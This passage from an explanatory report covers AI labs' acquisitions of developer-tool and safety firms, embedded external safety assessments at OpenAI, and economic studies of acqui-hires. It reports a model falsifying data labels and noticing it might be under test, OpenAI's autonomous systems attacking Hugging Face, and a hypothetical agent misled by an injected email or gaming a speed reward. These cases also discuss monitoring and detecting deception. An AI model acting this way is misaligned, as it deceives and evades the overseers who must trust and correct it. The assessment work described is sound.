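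It isn't clear how OpenAI managed this. In an older description of the library, OpenAI credits Stainless with generating it, while the October 2026 description mentions only OpenAI's API specification. OpenAI may have built its own generator or found a new supplier, possibly before the sale.

Smaller customers probably had more trouble. In *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, founder Rattray (2026) announced that the company would stop accepting new customers, projects and libraries that day and would wind down its hosted products. Existing customers could keep and modify the code they had generated, but without the service they would have to update it themselves or move to another generator.

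*We wrote up the Stainless wind-down* (2026), by Scalar, which sells a replacement, explains why moving off Stainless is awkward. The API description works with any generator, but it doesn't contain the command names that the customer chose in the Stainless settings file, so another generator may name the same commands differently. If the refund command changes from "refunds.create" to "createRefund", for example, every program that uses the old name stops working once its owner installs the new library.

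Scalar offers to read the old settings file and keep the names. Its account is partly a sales pitch, but it also lists seven alternatives and admits that some do things Scalar can't. One of them, OpenAPI Generator, is free, and Scalar notes that nobody can shut it down. So other suppliers remain, although Anthropic took a good one off the market.

The service may have closed simply because running it for hundreds of customers takes engineers, and Rattray wrote that the team would now focus on Claude. Anthropic also had plenty to gain from that team, which had worked on nearly every launch of Claude's API. The Information noted that ease of access matters more to labs as the differences between their models shrink.

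Still, Anthropic could have done more for its rivals by selling the service to another company or releasing the generator as open-source software. Neither announcement mentioned either possibility, and Anthropic's didn't mention the closure. Denying the tool to rivals may well have been a welcome side effect, but it was unlikely to be worth $300 million by itself.

### Astral and Pierre

OpenAI bought Astral and Pierre for Codex. Astral makes three free tools for Python, the language most AI researchers use. The first, uv, installs the other software a program needs, in versions that work together. Ruff finds common mistakes and tidies the code's layout, and ty checks that each part of a program receives the right kind of data.

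Such tools help agents by giving them quick, precise corrections. Suppose an agent writes a function that adds up refunds, but one of the amounts arrives as text instead of a number. A checker can point to the faulty line within seconds, so the agent can fix the code before running it. Otherwise, the agent may discover the mistake only when the program crashes, or not at all if that line rarely runs.

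OpenAI wanted Codex to plan changes, run tools, check results and maintain software, as well as write code. Its announcement doesn't mention using Astral's tools before the purchase. Some of OpenAI's many Python programmers almost certainly did, but that is very different from building a product on them, as Anthropic had with Bun. Astral's founder would have had little reason to hide it if OpenAI had built a product on Astral's tools, since that would have made the deal easier to explain to users.

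OpenAI also made a weaker commitment to Astral's users than Anthropic made to Bun's. Sumner had promised that the same people would keep working on Bun full-time, which outsiders can check in the project's public record. OpenAI planned to "support" Astral's open-source tools after the deal closed, which could mean a full team or one engineer who fixes urgent faults. Astral's team was to join Codex, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) also reported.

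OpenAI used Pierre's software in its Codex app before buying the company. OpenAI (2026) told Codex users that anyone who had browsed files or reviewed a change in the app had already used it. Pierre's Trees library displays a project's folders in a sidebar, and its Diffs library marks the lines that have changed. Both are free, and both matter more when agents write the code, because the programmer's job becomes reviewing the agents' changes.

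Pierre's paid product, Code Storage, addresses a different problem. Programmers keep their work in Git, a system that records every version of a project and lets people work on separate copies before combining them. A programmer might save changes a few times a day, but if the same programmer runs 20 agents that each save every five minutes, the system receives 240 changes an hour. 吕 (2026) explains in *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地* that the limits and review steps of existing services suit the pace of human programmers and become bottlenecks for agents.

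Code Storage is a Git service for this faster pace. Pierre says it cut the time that one customer, the AI company Lovable, needed to retrieve code by about 70% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*). The figure comes from the supplier and covers only that customer, though retrieval time is at least easy to measure.

OpenAI was also able to solve much of this problem itself. Two days before announcing the purchase, it had described Pando, a Git system for its own engineers and agents. 吕 reported that Pando had cut the typical delay in sending code to storage by nearly 80%. OpenAI therefore probably bought Pierre to save time and get a skilled team, rather than to solve a problem it couldn't solve itself. Pierre's team had about 15 developers, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *OpenAI encaminha compra da Pierre Computer, startup rival do GitHub* (2026).

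Some observers thought OpenAI had a bigger aim, which was to use its own storage service to host its customers' code as well as write it. Many companies store their code on GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and also a competitor. OpenAI has not announced that it will compete with GitHub, but it hopes to shape how the whole industry stores and tracks its code.

Code Storage's customers have less assurance than the users of Trees and Diffs. Newsroom America reported that customers could keep using Code Storage after the deal closed while OpenAI brought the service's features into Codex, which leaves open whether they can use it afterward. Jornal 24 Horas reported that this work would begin to reach Codex in 2027.

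### What a customer knows that outsiders don't

Labs often buy their own suppliers, but not always. Anthropic had built products on Bun and Stainless before buying them, and OpenAI had built part of Codex on Pierre's libraries. OpenAI had also worked with Neptune before buying it, and Opaque may be another supplier bought by its customer. Astral doesn't clearly fit this pattern, and there is no sign that Anthropic used Vercept's product.

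A lab that has used a product for months has information that no outsider can get. Anthropic could use Claude Code's crash reports to work out how many crashes came from Bun. It knew how long Bun's engineers took to fix a fault, and whether the fix lasted. It had seen how Stainless's team behaved in the days before a launch. It could also estimate what replacing either product would cost, because its engineers had connected Claude's software to both.

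A lab gains such knowledge only about the products it has used. OpenAI had tested Pierre's free libraries, Trees and Diffs, on a large number of Codex users, so it had good reason to trust the engineers who wrote them. But it isn't known to have used Code Storage, Pierre's main commercial product, and its experience with the libraries was only indirect evidence that the storage service worked well.

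Like Anthropic, OpenAI had used Stainless for years, and an OpenAI employee had publicly praised the Stainless team for improving OpenAI's API as well as its libraries. Anthropic therefore had no obvious advantage over OpenAI in judging what Stainless was worth, which may be one reason the price was high.

Outsiders can identify some of the software a lab uses. Many open-source licences require anyone who distributes the software to include a copyright notice, so the notices in an app reveal some of its components. Descriptions of public code libraries sometimes name the tools that produced them, as OpenAI's did. An investor could use these clues to list suppliers that a lab might want to buy.

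The list would be very long, however. If a lab relies on 500 outside products and buys two of their makers in a year, a supplier's chance of being bought that year is only 0.4%. These figures are illustrative, but modern software commonly contains hundreds of outside components. Being a supplier probably makes a start-up much more likely to be bought, but from an extremely low starting point.

When a customer buys a company, the purchase is much better evidence that the product is useful than that it solved a hard problem. Bun and Stainless, for example, did work that other engineers knew how to do, and Anthropic paid for quality, speed and security of supply.

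In these cases, whether a product is open source or hosted is a better guide to its survival than whether the buyer already used it. Anthropic relied on both Bun and Stainless, but kept Bun open to everybody and closed Stainless. The buyers promised to continue the open-source tools, which others could have copied anyway, and closed Vy and Stainless's hosted products, which cost money and staff time to run. Code Storage is also a hosted service, so its customers would be wise to plan for its closure.

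| Company and buyer | Stated aim | Prior use by the buyer | Fate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, Anthropic | Make Claude Code faster and more stable | Claude Code had used it since July 2025 | Anthropic promised to keep it open source, with the same team |
| Vercept, Anthropic | Improve Claude's ability to operate a computer | None reported | Vy was to close on 25 March 2026 |
| Astral, OpenAI | Extend Codex to more of the work of software development | Likely among staff, but not mentioned by OpenAI | OpenAI planned to support the open-source tools |
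| Stainless, Anthropic | Connect Claude to more data and tools | It generated all of Anthropic's official libraries | Hosted products are closing, and customers keep their generated code |
| Pierre, OpenAI | Expand Codex's tools for writing and reviewing code | The Codex app used Trees and Diffs | The libraries stay open source, while Code Storage continues for now |

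## Purchases that were discussed but not made, and the alternatives to buying

In 2026 OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes software flaws. Both companies' work is closer to safety and security than that of Bun or Stainless. By early December OpenAI had bought neither but was working with both, which raises the question of what a lab gains by owning such a company.

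### What Goodfire's tools do

A log records what an agent did, but not why. If the refund agent in the earlier examples pays a false claim, it may have mistaken the attacker's email for an instruction from its employer. Or it may have detected that the claim was false and paid anyway, because its training rewarded closing cases quickly. These faults need different fixes, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong.

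Interpretability researchers look for the answer in the model's internal calculations. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, because it helps to represent many different ideas. One common method of making sense of the numbers works like this:

1. Researchers record the numbers while the model processes a very large amount of text.
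2. They train a second, simpler network to rewrite each list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands.
3. They look at which texts activate each feature most strongly, and label it. One feature might respond to urgent demands for money, another to claims of authority.
4. They turn a feature down and run the model again. If the agent stops paying false claims, the feature probably helped to cause the mistake.

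Goodfire sells a "model design environment", as the company-comparison page *Goodfire vs OpenAI* calls it. Developers use it to find the circuits, or connected internal parts of a model, that produce a behaviour, and then retrain them.

The features account for only part of what happens inside a model, and their labels are a matter of judgement. A behaviour can also have a second cause that nobody has found. If developers train a model until its "deception" feature stops activating, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may still deceive them in ways the feature doesn't detect. In the second case, the developers have also lost their warning signal. Many safety researchers therefore want to keep some internal measurements out of training and use them only to check the model.

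### Why OpenAI did not buy Goodfire

Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Within months, OpenAI was considering a price at least four times as high. Goodfire's technology may have improved in that time, but OpenAI's need for it had certainly grown, because its staff were trying to explain the summer's security breaches. That urgency may account for some of the increase in price.

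The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the talks concerned "a possible acquisition or partnership". Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. If that work is as controversial as the headline suggests, OpenAI may have wanted a particular researcher or a small chance of a breakthrough rather than a settled solution. Either could be worth a lot to a lab of its size.

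The reason the talks failed is less well documented than the price. Mowshowitz, linking to a post on X about The Information's article, wrote that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal. The article's public summary covers the price, the breaches and Altman's conversations, but not why the talks failed, so this explanation is best treated as second-hand.

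"More valuable" could also refer to either money or safety. An independent Goodfire can sell to several labs, whereas OpenAI's rivals would hesitate to let its subsidiary examine their models. Financially, refusing $5 billion makes sense if the owners see more than a 25% chance that the company will one day be worth $20 billion, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing. But the founders may also have accepted worse financial odds because they thought their methods would do more for safety if several labs used them. Either way, the report of a $5 billion offer helps Goodfire in its next funding round.

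Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome. It was one of several investors that joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, which Menlo Ventures led. A small shareholder can't normally block a sale, but it gets its share of the price. If Anthropic had owned 2% (an illustrative figure), OpenAI would have paid its main rival $100 million.

When acquisition talks fail, a start-up may be sold to other buyers or stay independent. Windsurf's owners wanted to sell. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* describes how Google and another AI company, Cognition, divided the start-up between them soon after OpenAI's bid collapsed. Goodfire stayed independent and formed a partnership with OpenAI.

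### The embedded assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own and how well companies control them. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, where a model secretly works against its developers.

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, but outside testers often get very little time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it also wrote that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse elsewhere, so Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about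 Astra's alignment either way.

More time with the finished model would not solve the whole problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The post cites that summer's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a site where developers share AI models. Apollo traced the problem to a much earlier stage of development than outsiders usually test. Safety also depends on company procedures that testing the model alone doesn't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model.

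In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Each assessor has a narrower job under the November agreements than those promises described.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records |
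| Goodfire | Training runs, using its interpretability platform | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second study, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with at least one internal-only model and the models' raw reasoning |

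METR's and Apollo's assessments could produce evidence that outsiders can't get from a finished model. For example, METR can compare versions saved at different points in training to see when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

#### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's rules for the programme include cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Without that wait, an assessor's staff might go easy on a company that could soon hire them. Under a similar rule in US financial auditing, an accounting firm can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

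AI safety is a small field and people often change employers, as Cammarata did, so a strict rule could exclude many of the best-qualified assessors. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest when it approves them, but this gives OpenAI some control over who assesses it.

Goodfire has the most obvious conflicts of interest of the four. Anthropic owns part of it, and OpenAI recently wanted to buy it and might try again. A sceptic could see any praise from Goodfire for OpenAI's training as an attempt to get a better offer, and OpenAI could cite Anthropic's stake to cast doubt on any serious flaw Goodfire reported.

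#### What the assessors can publish

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

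Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right about where the worst risks arise. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so at least some people outside the company's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

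Labs have some good reasons to review reports in advance. A description of how to evade a monitoring system could help an attacker, and the assessors may see trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time, but they usually set a deadline.

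In an earlier review, METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI reviewed the assessment before publication, and METR reported that this didn't change its conclusions. But METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. The reference had helped explain how OpenAI responded to one of METR's recommendations. The loss was small, but it made it harder to see how outside criticism had changed OpenAI's work.

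#### Criticism and OpenAI's answer

Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer with a serious worry might stay silent.

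Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired in October, for reasons the two sides dispute.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, which it expects to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

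This addresses the complaint about employees better than the one about publication, because OpenAI still has a large say in what counts as confidential. The main check on that is the assessors' right to report what OpenAI withheld. Transluce will list its requests for further access and OpenAI's decisions, so readers can see whether OpenAI refused a few minor requests or many important ones. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the findings need to influence decisions about development, which a good report can't guarantee.

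### Trail of Bits

Trail of Bits is too old to fit the term "start-up" well. Three security researchers founded it in 2012, and it has more than 100 staff, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟收购Trail of Bits，加码网络安全业务* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on The Information's report. Its customers have included Google, Meta and Microsoft, and it has recently audited software for OpenAI and Amazon.

Trail of Bits has never taken ordinary venture capital. Its only outside funding on record is about $10,000 from the US Defense Department in 2015 and a $1 million government payroll loan in 2020. Venture funds have to return money to their own investors, so they tend to push companies towards a sale or a stock-market listing. Without that pressure, Trail of Bits can carry on for as long as customers pay it, so 14 years without a sale is no sign that its work is poor.

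There is direct evidence that its work is good. Its system, Buttercup, came second and won $3 million in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19, at a cost of $181 per point scored, or about $40,000 for all 219 points.

In June 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI began Patch the Planet, a project in which Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software such as Python. By 13 October the project had confirmed 1,137 problems, but 76% of them had not yet been patched (杨, 2026, *OpenAI拟收购安全初创公司Trail of Bits*). OpenAI's models evidently help to find flaws faster than people can fix them.

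This backlog may partly explain OpenAI's interest. The volunteers who maintain open-source projects are more likely to accept patches from engineers they know, and Trail of Bits' chief executive, Dan Guido, attributes the firm's reputation to more than a decade of such work. OpenAI can't build that trust quickly by itself. But if the patches are waiting because the volunteers have no time to review them, buying Trail of Bits wouldn't help much.

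OpenAI also has a business motive. It recently hired Dali Rajic, a former Wiz executive, as chief revenue officer, and a respected team of auditors would help it sell security to large companies. But as with Promptfoo, the auditors' existing customers, such as Google or Microsoft, may not want OpenAI's employees to read their private code.

There appears to have been no news of a deal or an end to the talks since The Information reported them in mid-October.

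### Buying, investing, contracting and hiring

OpenAI has bought one security company since 2023. In November 2026 alone, it announced work with five outside groups: the four assessors and Cathedral, the security firm testing its defences. Purchases are therefore a poor measure of how much outside safety work a lab uses. Whether a lab buys a group or contracts with it also greatly affects how independent that group's work is.

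| Route | What the lab gets | Who decides what to publish | Can rival labs use the same team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The staff, the technology and control of both | The lab | Rarely |
| Minority investment | A share of future profits, and sometimes information | The outside company | Yes |
| Paid contract | The agreed work | Depends on the contract | Usually |
| Unpaid assessment | Findings, and some public credibility | The assessor, within agreed limits | Yes |
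| Direct hiring | A person's full-time work | The lab | No |

Buying a safety or security start-up makes sense for a lab that wants to improve its products, but not for one that wants a credible outside opinion, because the assessor would no longer be an outsider. If the team then found a dangerous flaw in a new model, the executives who wanted to release the model would also decide whether to tell the public about the flaw.

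If a lab invests in a start-up instead of buying it, the start-up remains free to publish and to serve other customers. But the start-up has a reason to avoid embarrassing the lab, and the lab has a reason to welcome bad news about its competitors. A small stake among many probably has little effect, but a start-up that got half its money from one lab would find it hard to criticise that lab.

A supplier under contract is under pressure not to criticise its customer because it hopes for renewal. In OpenAI's announcement of the Cathedral project, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example" before the tests had taken place. Such praise is normal in a joint announcement, but a supplier with one very large customer is unlikely to follow it with harsh public criticism. A company that sells to several labs can criticise any one of them more safely,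 which is another advantage of independence for Goodfire.

Transluce avoids the problem of fees by taking no payment. It still depends on OpenAI for access. The two plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, and OpenAI could offer less access that time if it disliked the first report.

Employees usually have the best access. They can read internal messages, talk to colleagues without an appointment and notice problems that nobody thought to include in a contract. But they normally need permission to publish, and the lab can dismiss them, so the public can't rely on them to report the problems that the lab needs them to fix.

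A lab can't buy METR or Transluce in the usual way because they are nonprofits. They have no shareholders to accept an offer, and US law requires charities to keep their assets for charitable purposes. No lab has bought them, but this isn't evidence about the quality of their work. A lab could still hire their researchers one by one, and a small nonprofit that lost its five most experienced people might have to abandon its assessments.

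## What studies of acquisitions have found

OpenAI and Anthropic have made too few purchases, most of them too recently, to show what usually happens after a lab buys a start-up. Economists' studies of thousands of older deals give some idea of how many staff stay, how many products survive, and why a buyer pays for a whole company when it could hire the people it wants. These results apply only partly to the labs, because most of the deals date from a time when engineers earned far less than AI researchers do now.

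### Why buyers don't just hire the staff

Drawing on interviews, Coyle and Polsky argued that social norms and the threat of informal sanctions lead many Silicon Valley companies to buy start-ups instead of hiring away their staff. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), the first reason Coyle gave for engineers to prefer a sale was their reputation with investors. Engineers who quit for a job at Google may leave their investors with nothing, and they may need those investors for their next company. A sale also helps founders save face. Coyle told BTPM (2012), a US public broadcaster, that a founder can go to a bar and announce "I just sold my company to Google", which sounds impressive even if the start-up was doing badly.

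If this account is right, a lab will pay a start-up's investors something even when it wants only the engineers. Coyle and Polsky found no settled rule for dividing the money, but expected investors to eventually get back what they had put in. Licence-and-hire deals fit this fairly well, because the buyer can use the licence fee to pay investors without buying the company.

The threat of sanctions from investors may be weaker in AI, where some job offers are so large that a founder has little need of investors' goodwill. Meta reportedly offered one of Vercept's founders about $250 million and hired him without buying Vercept. Interviews also can't show how common a motive is, and interviewees may prefer to give respectable reasons.

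In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (2024), Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke doubted some of the usual explanations for buying a start-up to get its staff. They pointed out that companies regularly hire whole teams directly, and that a buyer seeking a tax advantage may have to pay investors large sums that it would avoid by hiring. They suggested that buying the start-up removes a competing bidder for its staff. The buyer then has monopsony power, meaning it is the only employer bidding for certain workers and can pay them less.

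Their basic model has one engineer, one start-up and one potential buyer. These illustrative numbers show how it works:

- The engineer's work is worth $10 million to the start-up and $12 million to a lab.
- The engineer enjoys working at the start-up as much as an extra $1 million in pay.
- Neither employer can pay the engineer less than $2 million.

If the lab tries to hire the engineer, the start-up will bid up to $10 million, so the lab has to pay $11 million, which includes $1 million for the lost enjoyment. If the lab buys the start-up first, nobody else is bidding for the engineer and it can pay the minimum. The owners will sell for $8 million, because that is what they would earn by keeping the engineer at minimum pay.

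| | Lab hires the engineer | Lab buys the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's pay | $11 million | $2 million |
| Payment to the owners | Nothing | $8 million |
| Lab's total cost | $11 million | $10 million |

The lab saves $1 million and the engineer loses $9 million, most of which goes to the owners. The lab would buy the start-up even if the engineer's work were worth only $10.5 million to it. In that case, counting enjoyment, the engineer would do more good by staying.

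In a version of the model with several engineers, the lab has to pay for the whole company even if it wants only some of the engineers. With the numbers above, it would buy a start-up of ten engineers if it could use nine, but would hire directly if it could use only eight. The model therefore predicts that labs will buy small teams they can use almost entirely, and will poach engineers from larger companies. The purchase of Coefficient Bio, which had fewer than ten employees, is consistent with this prediction.

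But the model assumes that few employers can make full use of the engineer. Bar-Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that other potential buyers would weaken the motive for an acquisition. Anthropic can't pay a leading researcher the minimum if OpenAI, Google and Meta would all offer more. The model is more plausible for people whose knowledge is useful to only one lab, and such people are probably rare.

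### When a lab buys a team to keep it from a rival

Competition between labs has the opposite effect in the talent-hoarding model of Benkert and colleagues, because a firm hoards talent only if it fears that a competitor will use it. In the earlier example, a lab bought a team it couldn't use well because there was more than a 25% chance that its rival could. That threshold comes from a simple formula:

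(130 − 121) ÷ (100 − 64) = 25%

The top line is the loss from combining the lab with a team that suits it badly, since the two companies earn 130 apart and 121 together. The bottom line is the lab's loss if a well-matched rival got the team, which would cut the lab's profit from 100 to 64. Hoarding is therefore most attractive when the team is only slightly worse off at the lab and could help the rival a lot.

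The result depends on each firm knowing how well the team would suit it, but not how well the team would suit the competitor. The firms also find the start-up one after the other, so the first can make an offer before the second arrives. The start-up has no bargaining power, so it accepts 30, the amount it would earn by itself.

Hoarding becomes much less attractive if the start-up's owners can bargain. If the well-matched rival would earn 196 with the team, that is 66 more than the combined 130 that the rival and the start-up would earn separately. Owners who expect to get part of this gain later will ask the first lab for more than 30. With these numbers, hoarding is never profitable if the owners can get more than about 41% of the gain.

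So the theory applies best to obscure start-ups with weak owners. It doesn't fit Goodfire, which had well-known investors and reportedly turned down more than $5 billion. It also doesn't fit Stainless, because OpenAI and Google were customers and knew what its team could do.

The incentive to hoard disappears as the number of competing firms grows large, because each has less to lose from any one rival's purchase. In one of the paper's examples, however, the incentive was stronger with three firms than with two. There are few frontier labs, so hoarding is at least possible. It is also more likely if a dominant firm faces a challenger and usually finds start-ups first.

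Benkert and colleagues also considered minority investments, which can be a cheaper substitute for a purchase if they let the investor block a sale to a competitor. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire would work this way only if it came with a right to block such a sale, which small investors seldom have.

Another version of the model, which includes an economic downturn, predicts that firms that hoard talent hire more people beforehand and may lay off more of them afterwards. Outsiders could test this in a slump by comparing layoffs among acquired staff with layoffs among other employees. While the labs are still expanding, hoarded teams are hard to distinguish from other teams.

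### Whether acquired staff stay

The best evidence on retention comes from US Census employment records. In *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) followed staff from 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared about 230,000 of these workers with 1.6 million regular hires who joined the same buyers in the same year. The two groups were matched by earnings, age and gender.

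In the first year after the acquisition, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave.

Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most acquired workers have no say in the sale. To test this, Kim measured how entrepreneurial each company was by the share of its departing employees who went to start-ups. Acquired workers were more likely to leave if their old company scored higher than the buyer. Ordinary hires who moved from a higher-scoring company to a lower-scoring one were hardly more likely to leave, presumably because they knew what they were choosing.

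The departures could also mean that buyers wanted the technology and dismissed the people. If so, departures should be more common from start-ups with patents, but Kim found no meaningful difference. This explanation remains possible, particularly for software start-ups whose technology isn't patented, because the records don't distinguish resignations from dismissals.

The employees a buyer most wants to keep seem to be the most likely to leave. From the second year, the highest-paid quarter of acquired workers were disproportionately likely to leave. Kim suggests that they may have waited until much of their stock had vested. Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, found a similar pattern using over 30 million résumés and two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. The gap in departures between acquired and ordinary hires was wider for senior and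 highly educated staff, and departures were highest in important executive, technical and sales roles. According to Bar-Isaac and colleagues, the acquired employees in that study stayed for 1.75 years, and similar direct hires for 3.1 years.

Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which staff at the acquired start-ups founded new companies. One possible reason is that the new owner has other priorities, so people with good ideas pursue them elsewhere. If this happens at the labs, some of the security expertise they buy will end up in new start-ups.

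*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), the published version of the retention study, found a smaller retention gap when the founders stayed, when workers had been at the start-up longer, and when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit. These findings suggest that Anthropic will keep a larger share of Bun's team, which was to continue the same project under the same founder, than of Vercept's, which had already lost a founder and was about to close its product.

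Experience with acquisitions also seems to help buyers keep staff. In deals where the start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer, staff turnover was 0.9 percentage points lower for each earlier purchase the buyer had made. OpenAI has made at least 20 purchases and Anthropic six. At that rate, OpenAI's 14 extra purchases would make its turnover about 13 points lower than Anthropic's. That estimate is probably too high, because OpenAI made most of its purchases within two years and had little time to learn from the results.

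There are good reasons to doubt that a third of the staff labs acquire will leave within a year. The start-ups in Kim's sample brought their buyers an average of about 62 workers each (230,000 ÷ 3,700), excluding founders and the earliest employees. Pierre had about 15 developers, and in a team that small, many people will have helped to found the company or had some say in the sale. Bar-Isaac and colleagues cite a study by Chatterji and Patro of 98 technology acqui-hires from 2009 to 2013, averaging about six workers each, in which 90% of the workers stayed for more than a year. That rate may be a better guide to the labs' smallest purchases.

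Pay at AI labs could raise or lower departure rates. Large share packages that employees lose if they leave early should encourage them to stay. But once they own the shares, they may be rich enough to leave, and rival labs are ready to hire them. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 will eventually make its employees' shares easier to sell, so departures could come later than in Kim's data and in larger numbers.

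### A test with public employment profiles

Anyone could use LinkedIn, where many people list their employers and dates, to check Kim's main prediction that acquired staff leave sooner than ordinary hires. Xiao and Lindholm Dahlstrand (2024), in *Acqui-hiring and deep-tech ventures*, used such profiles to study 213 purchases of Swedish technology companies. They traced founders, managers and other key employees for up to four years after each sale, and counted a purchase as an acqui-hire if at least one of them had stayed with the company or moved to the buyer.

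Only 47 purchases (22%) met this test. The share was 39% among companies working on what the study called deep tech, which includes AI and cyber security, and 19% among the rest. Companies with weak finances were no more likely to be classed as acqui-hires, which is some evidence against the view that acqui-hires are mostly rescues. But the definition is very loose, because a founder may stay after a sale in which the buyer mainly wanted the product. Bun would count as an acqui-hire under this definition, even though Anthropic badly needed its software.

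A study of the labs could avoid this problem by measuring retention without trying to infer the motive:

1. On the day a lab announces a purchase, record the names and jobs of the start-up's staff. Someone who starts later will miss people who have already left and changed their profiles.
2. Find people in similar jobs whom the lab hired directly at about the same time.
3. Check where both groups work one year and two years after the deal closes.

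If Kim's rates applied to a lab, about 66 of every 100 acquired staff would still be there after a year, compared with 88 of every 100 direct hires. With 100 people in each group, a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance. In a single team of 15, about five people would leave instead of two, and that difference could easily be chance. Colleagues also tend to leave together, so ten teams of ten would give better evidence than one team of 100.

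Humanloop and Statsig both announced their deals more than 12 months ago, so a study could already cover the first year after each deal. Promptfoo's staff will reach that point in March 2027 at the earliest. The results would be approximate because some people never update their profiles. Profiles also can't show why people left, but job titles might show whether Promptfoo's engineers were still working on security.

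### How often the products disappear

*Mergers in the digital economy* (Gautier and Lamesch, 2021) examined 175 purchases that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made from 2015 to 2017. It found that most of the products did not survive under their original brand, especially if the start-up was young. *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) extended the work to 327 purchases up to 2021 and checked what had become of each product by January 2025.

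| Buyer | Purchases | Still offered, alone or within another product | Gone | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 82 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Amazon | 49 | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Apple | 60 | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| Meta | 43 | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| Microsoft | 93 | 44% | 49% | 6% |
| All five | 327 | 30% | 61% | 9% |

Buyers differ widely in how often they keep a start-up's product on sale. Apple rarely does, while Microsoft does almost half the time, partly because it buys game studios and lets them keep operating. An average across buyers could therefore be a poor guide to what either OpenAI or Anthropic does.

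AI products disappeared even more often. *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) reports that 46 of the 56 products from AI companies that the same five firms bought between 2015 and 2021 (82%) had disappeared. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Bottan and Gautier think the likely reason is that buyers of AI companies care more about the technology than the product, but the figure would be the same if buyers wanted the staff.

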